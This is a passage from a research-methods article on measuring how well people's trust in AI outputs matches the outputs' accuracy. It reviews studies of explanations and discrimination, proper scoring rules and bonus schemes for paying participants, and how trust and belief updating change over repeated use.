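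The longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. To support the claim that these were the same, Steyvers and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. This is better evidence of no difference than a non-significant test result, but it is only moderate and doesn't measure how large a difference might remain.

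The subtraction artefact can't explain the effect of length. Each question appeared about equally often with every style of explanation, so the answers were about equally accurate across styles. The higher ratings were a real change in people's judgments.

#### A simulated improvement

People also responded strongly to how sure an explanation sounded. Steyvers and colleagues used this to estimate what would happen if a model sounded sure only when its confidence was high. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, AUC rose from 0.589 with default explanations to 0.694, and ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.150.

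These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good values of ECE and AUC on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, AUC was 0.649 and ECE was 0.203, so a little more than half of the improvement remained. No participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so none had a chance to learn what the wording meant.

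Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their ratings but not the accuracy of their answers. Most lacked the knowledge to find the right answer when they suspected the model was wrong. People who could look things up might have gained more.

#### The choice of questions

The models were less accurate in this study than they usually are, because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally. GPT-3.5 was right on 55 per cent of the selected questions and PaLM2 on 50 per cent. On trivia, accuracy was 63 per cent for the selected questions but 85 per cent for the 5,000 they were drawn from, so a participant who expected the model's usual accuracy would have seemed to overtrust it by 22 points.

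The selection of questions can't fully explain the high ECE. PaLM2's accuracy on the full set was 51 per cent, only one point higher than on the selected questions, yet the people who judged its answers had the highest ECE of all. The selection also affected discrimination, because it was based on the model's confidence. For trivia, the AUC of the confidence scores was 0.85 on the full sample and 0.78 on the selection.

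### Evidence from newer models

All three models are now several generations old. More recent experiments have mostly asked for yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities, so they say little about ECE, but their results can be converted to AUC. If someone either accepts or rejects each output, her AUC is

½ + ½ × (share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted)

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that the participants would understand but could not solve. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were correct, and 25 people took part in each of five conditions. The shares of wrong answers accepted and the AUCs below follow from the paper's figures:

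| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 0.54 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65 | 52 | 0.56 |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 75 | 58 | 0.58 |
| Full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 0.60 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68 | 47 | 0.60 |

The best of these values is about the same as in the experiments with GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. Users of a much more capable model were not noticeably better at recognising its mistakes, although the problems were also harder.

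The table doesn't support the sharp contrast Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the full reasoning merely persuaded them. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 points more of the correct answers and 2 points more of the wrong ones, and their AUC was as high as that of people who saw arguments on both sides. People who saw the full reasoning and people who saw both sides differed in how willing they were to accept answers in general. With about 200 verdicts per condition, the standard error of each AUC is roughly 0.035 even before accounting for each person giving several verdicts, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

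The same paper calls the condition with arguments on both sides better calibrated because people accepted 57.3 per cent of the answers, close to the 50 per cent that were correct. People who saw no explanation also accepted 57.3 per cent, with an AUC of 0.54. Again, comparing averages doesn't distinguish people who recognise some of the mistakes from people who are nearly guessing.

Other experiments suggest that explanations help more when users can follow and check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which require reasoning but no legal knowledge. Those who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 60 per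 cent for the AI alone and 48.5 per cent for people who saw only its answers.

The effect of length is also less clear than it was. Friedman and colleagues estimated that people recognised 54 per cent of wrong answers of medium length, but only 25 per cent of short ones and 31 per cent of long ones. This evidence is weak because there were few wrong answers, but it doesn't suggest that longer text is always more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), length did not predict how much a chatbot changed people's confidence. The researchers warn that length rose and fell with the personal details they had added to the answers, so their analysis can't separate the two effects.

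Models' confidence isn't always a better guide than users' ratings. Steyvers and colleagues measured it from the model's internal probabilities, which most chatbots don't show users. Users can ask a model to state its confidence, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, overstated their accuracy on average. Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the worst model by 59.6.

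*When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which confidence indicators and sources affected how accurate a chatbot's answers seemed. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, so an experiment that collected ratings only after revealing the outcome would have missed them.

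## Paying participants for accurate estimates

A participant who gets a flat fee for rating twenty outputs earns just as much by clicking at random. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021), a review of ways to measure beliefs, warns that people who aren't paid for accuracy may make little effort and fall back on an easy answer such as 50 per cent, or may shade their answers to look good or to justify something they have already done. Researchers therefore often add a bonus for accurate estimates.

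The bonus should depend on how close the ratings come to the outcomes, not on whether they are high or low. Paying for high ratings inflates them, but the opposite mistake is easier to make. Suppose a study encourages careful checking by paying participants 50p for every wrong output they rate below 50 per cent. Participants earn the most by rating every output below 50 per cent, and the researcher will then find severe undertrust.

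### Why the obvious rule fails

Paying participants according to the distance between rating and outcome can reward them for exaggerating their confidence. This linear rule pays 1 − |r − y|, where r is the rating and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a participant believes that an output has a 0.8 chance of being correct. If she reports 0.8, she gets 0.8 when the output is correct and 0.2 when it is wrong, so her expected payment is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she reports 1.0, she gets 1 when it is correct and nothing when it is wrong, so her expected payment is 0.80.

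In general, a participant with belief p who reports r expects to earn (1 − p) + r(2p − 1). This rises with r when p is above 0.5 and falls when p is below it, so the best report is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A participant who understood the rule would therefore seem to trust most outputs completely.

Most people don't work out that a linear rule rewards exaggerated answers. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, used a version of the rule with 60 people, who answered questions alone and then in pairs. When 12 of the 20 balls in a jar were red, 90 per cent of the individuals and all the pairs correctly gave the chance of drawing red as 60 per cent. But on another question, where both partners in a pair believed the answer was 60, one noticed that answering 100 gave them a better chance of winning money and persuaded the other to enter it. A researcher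 using a linear rule therefore can't tell whether participants who give a rating of 100 per cent trust the model completely or understand how the payment works.

### The quadratic rule

Squaring the distance solves the problem. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (r − y)², which is 1 minus the participant's Brier score on that output. Someone with belief p who reports r expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

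The participant controls only the last term, (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Her expected payment is therefore highest when she reports exactly what she believes. If her belief is 0.8, her expected payment is 0.84 when she reports 0.8 and 0.80 when she reports 1.0.

A payment rule is a strictly proper scoring rule if a person's expected payment is higher for reporting her true belief than for any other report (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). Infinitely many such rules exist. Meteorologists developed the first ones in the 1950s to reward honest forecasts.

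The proof assumes that people care only about their average earnings, but many would accept a lower average for a safer payment. Suppose the rule pays up to $8. Our participant gets $7.68 or $2.88 if she reports 0.8, depending on the outcome, and $6 for certain if she reports 0.5. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, her best report is about 0.74 rather than 0.8. A researcher would mistake her caution about money for lower trust in the model.

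### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, removes this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The score 1 − (r − y)² becomes the probability of winning. The participant either gets the prize or doesn't, so she has no safer middle amount to aim for, and a cautious person and a gambler should both want the best chance. This table gives the chances for several reports, with the last column calculated for someone whose belief is 0.8:

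| Report | Chance of prize if output is correct (%) | Chance if output is wrong (%) | Overall chance with a belief of 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Healy and Kagel point out that the rule's guarantee depends on participants combining the two middle columns into the last one, weighting each column by how likely they think its outcome is. Someone who looks at the two columns separately may see only that moving from 0.8 to 0.7 loses 5 points in one and gains 15 in the other.

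### What people do when they see the odds

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized rule on a question whose answer participants already knew. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn. Students saw the chance that it would pick red, such as 8 in 10, and then reported that chance on a slider, with $8 as the prize. Everyone read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw, for every slider position, their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. After each round, they saw their chance given the urn the computer had picked. Another group of 60 saw none of these numbers.

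Of the reports made with the numbers on screen, 41.5 per cent differed from the stated chance, compared with 21.7 per cent of those made without them. The groups hardly differed when the stated chance was 50 per cent (24.6 against 23.7 per cent). At stated chances of 20, 30, 70 and 80 per cent, 52.8 per cent of reports were false with the numbers and 20.3 per cent without.

The errors were also more often toward 50 per cent than away from it. Among the informed group's false reports at those four values, 54 per cent lay between the stated chance and 50 per cent, and 33 per cent lay between the stated chance and the nearer end of the scale. One student explained sticking to 50 per cent "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways."

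Misreporting is tempting because it reduces expected earnings so little. If a participant's belief is 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 per cent, which is worth 8 cents when the prize is $8. Reporting r when the belief is p lowers the chance of winning by (r − p)², so any error of 10 points lowers it by one percentage point. The apparent gain from misreporting is even larger for someone almost certain of an outcome. Reporting 0.89 instead of 0.99 raises the chance of winning from 2 to 21 per cent if the unlikely outcome occurs and barely lowers it if the likely one does.

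Three further results suggest that the displayed odds caused the pull to the centre. A third group, which had a calculator for the overall chance of winning, made fewer false reports (32.5 per cent) and showed no pull to the centre. A fourth group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance its answers had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. In a separate test, students picked their favourite pair of chances from the menu, with no mention of beliefs, and most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance. Students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

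The problem also occurs with the ordinary quadratic rule. When Danz and colleagues tested that rule online, 39.2 per cent of reports for stated chances other than 50 per cent were false if participants saw the payment figures, compared with 25.6 per cent if they didn't.

The students' later guesses are closer to judging an AI model's output, where nobody is shown the right probability. After seeing coloured balls drawn from the chosen urn, the students had to work out a new probability themselves. When the right answer was well away from both 50 per cent and the ends of the scale, 11.6 per cent of the informed group's guesses were exactly 50 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent of the uninformed group's.

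### How the pull to the centre hides overtrust

Users of a reasonably good model give most outputs more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct, so a pull to the centre mostly lowers their ratings. Danz and colleagues describe a report as a weighted average of the true probability and 0.5, and estimate a weight of 0.289 on 0.5 when the true probability is 0.2 or 0.8. A belief of 0.8 then becomes an average report of 0.8 − 0.289 × 0.3 = 0.71, and a belief of 0.2 becomes 0.29. If ratings of AI outputs shrink by the same amount, measured trust goes wrong as follows:

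| True belief | Model's accuracy on these outputs | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

Overtrust of 10 points almost disappears in the first row, and undertrust nearly doubles in the second. A researcher who paid only half the participants, and showed them the odds, could wrongly conclude that the bonus had eliminated their overtrust when it had only changed the estimates they reported.

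Moving ratings toward 50 per cent also reduces measured discrimination. If a participant believes that each correct output has a 0.8 chance of being right and each wrong one a 0.2 chance, the difference between her average ratings shrinks from 0.60 to 0.43. AUC stays the same if all the ratings shrink smoothly, but it falls if she rates some outputs at exactly 50 per cent to be safe.

A distortion of this size can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest. When participants did not see the odds, men rated their chance of winning 15 points higher than women with the same performance did, in line with the original result. When participants saw the odds on screen, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant.

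### Does the finding hold up?

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull to the centre. Their report shows that the calculations are sound, but not that the effect would occur with other people. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to collect new data from 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight and has posted no results.

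Healy and Kagel's data are less alarming. Among individuals who saw the binarized rule with its odds on screen, 97 per cent gave the right answer for the jar with 60 per cent red balls and 85 per cent did so for a fair coin. Among those who saw no odds, 92 and 94 per cent did. Healy and Kagel suspect that the slider in the Pittsburgh experiment encouraged inexact answers, whereas their participants typed a number. But the right answers to their two questions were 60 and 50 per cent, so a pull towards 50 could change the answers only slightly or not at all. The students in Pittsburgh made most of their false reports at values further from 50 per cent.

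Chat messages show that 18 of the 61 pairs paid under the binarized rule either experimented with the odds or departed from a belief they had stated. One pair thought 90 per cent was right for a question about Australia's capital, then chose 100 because the odds on the screen seemed better. Showing people the odds can therefore move their reports towards the extremes as well as towards the middle. Healy and Kagel attribute most wrong answers on harder questions to confusion rather than strategy.

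Many trust studies recruit online, where participants are unlikely to study a payment rule for long. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule and another paid method with unpaid introspection, or simply asking. Both paid methods took more time and effort than simply asking, and neither made the reports more accurate. The binarized rule produced larger errors, and did so at every level of numerical skill, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study.

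The other paid method, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, also increased errors, but less systematically, and people who were good with numbers did better under it. In its clearest form, participants see a list and choose on each row between a prize if the output is correct and a known chance of the same prize, which rises from 1 to 100 per cent down the list. Someone who thinks the output is 80 per cent likely to be correct should choose the output on the rows up to 80 and the known chance on the rows after that. The row where she switches is her rating. The computer then picks a row at random and pays her according to her choice on that row.

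Healy notes in *Explaining the BDM* that participants do best by answering such a list honestly, as long as they never choose a gamble that is plainly worse. This is a weaker assumption than the binarized rule needs. The incentive is also weaker, because a 10-point error lowers the chance of winning the prize by only half a percentage point.

Despite these comparisons, payment could still help in trust studies. Reading a probability off the screen takes no effort, but checking an AI model's answer may take minutes, so a bonus could matter more for checking. Charness and colleagues likewise found that complex paid methods do no better overall than unpaid questions, but they suspect that simple payments would, such as a fixed prize for guessing a number exactly or one for coming close. They found very few studies that had compared such simple payments with unpaid questions.

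A simple payment works well for the question "How many of the 20 outputs were correct?" Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends paying for a correct guess, or for one within a set distance if many answers are possible. This rewards participants for giving the number they think most likely rather than their average estimate. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that all 20 outputs were correct and a 40 per cent chance that only 10 were. Her average estimate is 16, but she has the best chance of being paid if she answers 20. The difference is usually much smaller, since few people expect a model to do either perfectly or terribly.

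### Prizes for the best estimators

Giving a bonus only to the best estimators is cheap and easy to explain, but it can give people a reason to misreport their estimates, even under a proper scoring rule. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening and another believes it has a 90 per cent chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If she instead reports more than 90 per cent, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80 per cent chance. Exaggerating would lower her average score, but the bonus depends only on her rank.

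The same thing can happen with 20 ratings and a bonus for the top 10 per cent, the share that received one in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Suppose 100 people rate the same 20 outputs, each output has an independent 0.8 chance of being correct, and 99 of the people report 0.8 every time. If the last participant does the same, everyone ties and she has a 10 per cent chance of a bonus. If she reports 0.9 every time, she beats all the others whenever at least 18 outputs are correct, which happens about 21 per cent of the time, so overstating her trust roughly doubles her chance of a bonus.

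Some forecasters do use such tactics. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict basketball results, who modelled what his competitors would submit and chose the forecasts most likely to place him in the top five.

Adding more cases doesn't necessarily make contestants report honestly. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving her reports towards those of her rivals, however many events there are. This makes her score less variable and protects her lead, while weaker forecasters gain by exaggerating. In a trust study, the best judges might therefore report too little confidence and the worst too much. They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure what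 the other will report.

A researcher who can afford only one prize can award it by lottery. In the method that Witkowski and colleagues propose, a better score raises a participant's chance of winning but never guarantees the prize. With two participants, each one's chance can be ½ plus half the difference between her quadratic score and her rival's. Against a rival who reports 0.9, the forecaster with a belief of 0.8 has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if she honestly reports 0.8, and a 49.4 per cent chance if she reports 0.95.

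### Yes-or-no judgments and stakes

Participants may find it easier to judge whether each output is correct, with a fixed payment for every right verdict. This rewards honest verdicts but reveals little about confidence, because the best answer is "correct" whether a participant thinks the output has a 51 or a 99 per cent chance of being right. Suppose a user judges 20 outputs from a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, and she can't tell the good outputs from the bad ones. Her best strategy is to call all 20 correct, which earns her about 16 payments. Comparing her 100 per cent of "correct" verdicts with the model's 80 per cent accuracy would suggest 20 percentage points of overtrust, even if she knows the accuracy exactly.

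Such verdicts do measure discrimination, and the researcher can move the threshold by changing the payments. Suppose a participant earns £1 for saying "correct" when the model's answer is correct and £3 for saying "wrong" when it is wrong. To get the highest average payment, she should say "correct" only when she thinks the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be correct. The payments must be the same in every condition, or verdicts may differ between conditions for reasons unrelated to trust.

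The amount a participant bets on an output depends on her attitude to risk as well as her belief that the output is correct. Suppose participants get 10 tokens per output and can bet any number of them, at even odds, that it is correct. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bet all 10 whenever she thinks the output is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her money should bet a share of 2p − 1, where p is her belief, so she should bet 6 tokens if her belief is 0.8. A more cautious person with the same belief might bet 3, and a researcher using that formula would wrongly infer a belief of 0.65. Bets can therefore show which outputs a person trusts more, or how her trust falls after an error in a betting game, but they don't show whether she trusts the model too much.

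Asking participants to choose between two bets with the same prize avoids this difficulty. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) revisits an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which people voted on whether a bonus should depend on their performance or on a lottery. When the task was hard and money was at stake, most people's votes suggested that they expected to do worse than others.

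The same choice works for AI outputs. Suppose a participant can choose between a bet that pays £5 if the output is correct and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of paying £5. If she chooses the bet, she presumably thinks the output is at least 70 per cent likely to be correct. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter because both options pay the same amount, although a dislike of unknown odds could still make her favour the lottery. One such choice is quick and concrete, and may be enough to show whether trust is above an important threshold. Repeating it with many different chances of winning the lottery produces the list described above.

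### Paying for estimates and paying for decisions

Paying participants only for good decisions, such as correct final diagnoses, gives them no financial reason to think about their trust ratings or report them honestly. Such payment also reflects their own skill and the effort of checking, so it can change how much they rely on a model without changing how much they trust it.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this in a simple model. A person earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost λ if she solves the problem herself. If she is right with probability P_H and the AI with probability P_AI, she does best to accept the AI's answer when

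P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a participant earns 6p for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and solving the problem herself takes effort that she values at 1p. That effort is worth 1/6 of the reward, so avoiding it makes up for a drop in accuracy of about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 80 per cent of the time on her own, she should still accept the answers of an AI that is right only 65 per cent of the time. An observer would call this over-reliance, even though she may know exactly how accurate the AI is.

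Holstein and colleagues then varied the payments in an experiment with 180 people, split into three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves. The baseline group earned 6p per right answer. The static-bonus group earned 3p per right answer, plus 3p if they had classified the picture themselves. The dynamic-bonus group also earned 3p per right answer, plus 6p if they had classified the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

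| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted without trying (%) | 50.5 | 13.0 | 19.9 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 64.3 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI (%) | 49.9 | 48.2 | 57.3 |
| Answers that matched the AI's after choosing to solve (%) | 17.3 | 45.4 | 31.8 |

Acceptance fell by three-quarters under the static bonus, although the AI and the information about it were the same. The last row suggests that much of this fall did not reflect a loss of trust, so using acceptance as a measure of trust would have overstated the loss. Some matching answers were surely honest agreement, but participants admitted that when they agreed with the AI, they sometimes chose to "solve" pictures just to collect the bonus.

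The effect on acceptance is far too large to be due to chance, but the effects on accuracy are doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report t statistics of about 5 and 6 for differences in overall accuracy of roughly 0.1 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference that small would normally give a t of about 0.5. Their method of weighting participants probably treated the sample as much larger than it was. The dynamic bonus may well help people where they usually beat the AI, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

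A study that needs both estimates and decisions must keep participants from hedging one against the other. If a participant earns money when an output she accepted is correct, she can protect herself by estimating a low chance that it is correct, which pays well if it is wrong. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had bet more on an event also gave more biased probabilities for it, which suggests they were hedging. Other experiments found no hedging. Researchers usually guard against it by paying for only one answer, drawn at random from all the estimates and decisions, so that participants can't offset a loss on one answer with a gain on another. Charness and colleagues also advise against revealing results before participants have given their estimates.

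Researchers seldom design these payments carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by paid online workers. Researchers offered bonuses in 52 of them, most often for accuracy, but rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. Only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results, and only 5 discussed how the researchers had explained the payment to participants. Eight didn't mention payment at all. The few studies that varied the stakes had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust, at least within the small range it tested.

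Kaur and colleagues propose five steps: decide what the payment is for, set a fair base rate, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of it, and consider how it may have shaped the results. In a worked example about a trip-planning study, they considered paying more for right answers when the AI was wrong, which would discourage blind acceptance. They rejected the idea because the study was supposed to measure how people rely on AI when nobody pays them to rely on it appropriately. A bonus for accurate trust ratings carries a milder risk of changing the behavior being studied, since it may make people check outputs more carefully than they would at work.

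### A recommended scheme

For a study with twenty outputs, the following scheme rewards accuracy without making high or low trust more profitable:

1. Pay everyone a fair flat fee for their time.
2. Offer one prize, such as £5, and let the computer draw one answer at random to decide whether the participant wins it.
3. For a case-wise probability, use the binarized rule. For a count of correct outputs, award the prize if the count is within one of the true number.
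4. If participants also make decisions, include these in the same draw and award the prize for a right decision, whether or not it follows the model.
5. Leave questionnaires out of the draw, because they have no right answers.
6. Explain the rule once in the instructions, and show no chances of winning on the rating screens.

Danz and colleagues tested an explanation of the binarized rule that uses two random numbers instead of formulas. Participants who read this explanation but saw no odds made false reports 24.5 per cent of the time, about the same rate as those who read no explanation. Their reports showed no bias toward the centre. Giving this explanation is also more open than telling participants nothing about how they can win.

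Healy and Kagel prefer the list of choices, also explained only in the instructions. Its drawback for trust research is that it pays more when people trust the model. Under the binarized rule, an honest participant who is rightly certain whether an output is correct or wrong always wins. Under the list, that participant always wins if the output is correct, but only about half the time if it is wrong.

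The instructions could read:

> You will receive £3 for taking part, and you can win a further £5. At the end, the computer will pick one of your answers at random, and only that answer can win the £5, so it is worth taking care over each one. If it picks a rating, it will draw two whole numbers from 1 to 100. If the output was correct, you win if your rating is at least as high as the smaller number. If the output was wrong, you win if your rating is below the larger number. If the computer picks your estimate of how many outputs were correct, you win if you are within one of the true number. You have the best chance of winning if you say what you really think. We are not looking for high or low ratings.

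The researcher should add a sentence telling participants what counts as correct. If decisions are also in the draw, the researcher should add another sentence explaining how a decision wins. The researcher can then use a short quiz to check that participants know an honest answer is their best choice.

The financial incentive for precision is tiny. If a participant gives a rating 10 points away from what she believes, her chance of winning the £5 falls by one percentage point, which is worth 5p if the computer picks that rating. The computer draws from 20 ratings and two counts, so her expected loss is less than a quarter of a penny. A larger prize would help only a little. The bonus can encourage people to take the task seriously and gives them no reason to exaggerate, but it can't make them distinguish 75 from 80 per cent.

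In online studies, paid methods have done no better than simple questions, so researchers should give a randomly chosen group only the flat fee, raised by the average bonus so that both groups earn the same on average. If the bonus group is better at telling the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, the bonus has probably made people look more carefully. If its ratings are only closer to 50 per cent, participants are probably being cautious to protect their bonus, and the flat-fee group's ratings are the better measure of trust.

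## Measuring calibration over repeated use

People who use a model every day see some of its successes and failures, so their trust can become better or worse calibrated over time. Researchers know little about how this works over weeks or months. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session and measure trust calibration straight afterwards. Nobody can therefore tell whether their effects last. People can still learn a good deal in one session, but averaging the results over all its cases hides whether they did.

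### Telling learning from drift

A fall in average trust over a session improves calibration only if trust was too high to begin with, and it may not reflect learning. Ratings can also fall because people get tired, start using the rating slider differently or happen to see harder cases towards the end. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, for example, ratings fell over the 15 cases even though participants never learned which outputs were correct.

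Drift in users' ratings can look like improved calibration. Two people might use a model that is 70 per cent accurate and start by rating every output at 85. By the end, one rates everything at 70, perhaps out of boredom, while the other gives correct outputs 79 on average and wrong ones 49. Both now average 70 and so have a signed gap of zero, but only the second has learned to spot errors. Researchers should therefore compare an early block of cases with a late one, and report both the signed gap and a measure of discrimination for each.

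The comparison works only if the blocks contain similar cases, so each participant should see the cases in a different random order. This also keeps all participants from starting with the same cases, on which the model might happen to do unusually well or badly. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites evidence that good and bad first impressions change how people rely on a system and how they think it works.

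Differences between early and late trials can hide a real change in trust. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model to test whether it became more persuasive after being right four times in a row. It persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it on the first question and 90 per cent on the fifth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But by design, about three-quarters of its first arguments were for true answers, compared with half of its last ones, and people generally found true answers more convincing. Compared with a group in which half of the first arguments were also for true answers, the rise was from 74 to 90 per cent, though the evidence for it was still weak (p = 0.04).

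### Learning with and without feedback

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues told some students the correct answer after every conversation and gave others no feedback. For each student, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent of students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

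The same comparison of people with and without feedback can be used to study trust ratings, although they measure something different from persuasion. Tiredness and habit affect both groups, so if their ratings change differently, the difference is probably due to what people learned from the outcomes. A study should also record how soon feedback came and for which cases, because outside the laboratory someone who rejects an output may never find out whether it was right.

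When trust is measured also affects the result. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people's trust generally rose as they watched an accurate system work, but dropped just after trusting it had led to a bad outcome. A researcher who asked about trust only after such failures would underestimate it.

### Measuring the starting belief

How much people should learn from a few outcomes depends on what they believed beforehand and how firmly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured both in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with task order balanced across people and errors placed at random. Before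 each task, they estimated how likely the AI was to get the next answer right. They also said what their estimate would be after seeing one correct answer or one wrong answer.

The distance between those last two answers shows how firm the starting belief is. Suppose a participant starts at 70 per cent and says she would move to 73 after a correct answer and to 63 after a wrong one. Bayes' rule treats her starting belief m₀ as if it came from n₀ earlier observations, so the two answers should differ by 1/(n₀ + 1). The difference is 0.10, which makes n₀ equal to 9. After t outcomes, s of them correct, her belief should be

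mₜ = (n₀m₀ + s)/(n₀ + t)

If the model gets three of ten grammar questions right, her estimate of its accuracy should end at (6.3 + 3)/19, or about 49 per cent. She would then overtrust the model by 19 points, even though she had updated her starting belief by as much as the evidence justified.

Participants' beliefs moved about half as far as this benchmark. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, so someone who ended one task 10 points higher started the next 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict, since skill at one task may be some evidence of skill at another. Whether or not the carryover is rational, a study with several tasks should ask for participants' starting beliefs again before each one.

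The average moved slowly because it combined many unchanged reports with fewer, larger changes. When the same researchers reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), they found that 67.3 per cent of reports were identical to the one before. The rest moved about 95 per cent as far as the benchmark, although looking only at those reports exaggerates how responsive people were. An unchanged report can mean that the participant ignored the outcome, rounded her answer or was tired of the question. It can also be correct. For example, if the participant with n₀ = 9 has reached 90 per cent and the AI's tenth answer is right, her belief should rise by only half a point.

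That can't explain the people whose reports never changed. Their reports started and ended an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's accuracy, while everyone else's average gap fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

### How quickly estimates settle

In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019) tracked both trust and estimated accuracy. Thirty people inspected drinking glasses with seven automatic monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 90 per cent. They completed 30 trials with each monitor, and a given monitor made the same number of errors in each block of ten. After each trial, participants saw whether the glass was really faulty, estimated the monitor's accuracy so far and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

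By the fifth trial, average trust followed the order of the monitors' accuracy, and it changed little after the 25th. The final accuracy estimates were close to the true values for the three best monitors but more than 10 points off for the three worst.

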